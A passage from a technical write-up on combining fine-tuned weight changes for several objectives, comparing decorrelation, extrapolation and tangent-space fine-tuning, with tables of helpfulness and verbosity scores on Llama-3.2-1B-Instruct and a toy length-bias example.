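| Neither step | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelation only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Extrapolation alone improved both scores, so leaving the simplex doesn't necessarily trade one objective for the other. But most of the gain came from decorrelation. With decorrelation in place, extrapolation added only about 0.1 to each score. Some of extrapolation's gain could come from giving the selection step more sets of weights to choose from.

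The decorrelated changes worked about as well as ordinary ones when applied individually. Replacing HSIC with a penalty that only makes the changes perpendicular generally gave worse trade-offs. Varying the strength of the HSIC penalty between 1 and 50 made little difference.

Decorrelation probably doesn't remove a shared bias, because the penalty compares parameters rather than behaviour. In the example with $a$ and $b$, one copy changed only $a$ and the other only $b$. The two changes are perpendicular, yet each raises the length bias from 1 to 3. Adding both in full gives the parameters (3, 3) and a bias of 9.

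### Mixing in the tangent space

A different solution is to make the model linear in its parameters. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, replaces the model with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Training then looks for a change $\Delta$ for each objective. Since the outputs are linear in $\Delta$, the effects of several changes simply add up.

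In the example, the approximation to $ab$ around (1, 1) is $1 + \Delta_a + \Delta_b$. Both copies still have a length bias of 3, and so does any combination whose weights sum to one, including (−1, 2). The bias interval therefore holds again for the linearized model's outputs, and a shared bias stays exactly the same. Adding both changes in full gives a bias of 5 instead of 9.

Erdogan tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one change for helpfulness and one for verbosity, counting lower verbosity as better. The helpfulness change had a weight of 1, and the verbosity change had a weight from 0 to 5. The table compares adding ordinary fine-tuning changes with adding changes trained in the linearized model. Each cell shows helpfulness, then verbosity.

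| Weights | Ordinary changes | Linearized changes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50.9, 50.1 | 56.6, 59.7 |
| (1, 1.5) | 50.1, 46.9 | 57.1, 57.3 |
| (1, 2) | 39.2, 24.4 | 55.8, 51.7 |
| (1, 3) | 33.3, 12.0 | 51.7, 37.1 |
| (1, 4.5) | 32.9, 10.0 | 46.6, 24.3 |

Helpfulness dropped sharply between weights of 1.5 and 2 with ordinary changes, but declined gradually with linearized ones. This is partly because the same weights produced much less verbose answers with ordinary changes. Even at the same verbosity of about 24, though, helpfulness was 46.6 with linearized changes and 39.2 with ordinary ones. The linearized model didn't reach the lowest verbosity scores, and training it took about 3.5 hours per objective instead of 2.5.

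The exact reward scores may be unreliable. Each is an average over only 100 prompts, and the ordinary model with weights (1, 0) scored 31.5 for helpfulness in one series of tests and about 51 in two others. All the weights were non-negative, so the experiment did not test the prediction that subtraction works better in the linearized model.

Helpfulness didn't change linearly with the weight on the verbosity change, even in the linearized model. It rose from 51.8 at a weight of 0 to 57.1 at 1.5, then fell to 44.7 at 5. The approximation makes the scores for each next token linear in the weights, but the model generates text from those scores, and a different early word can lead to a completely different answer.
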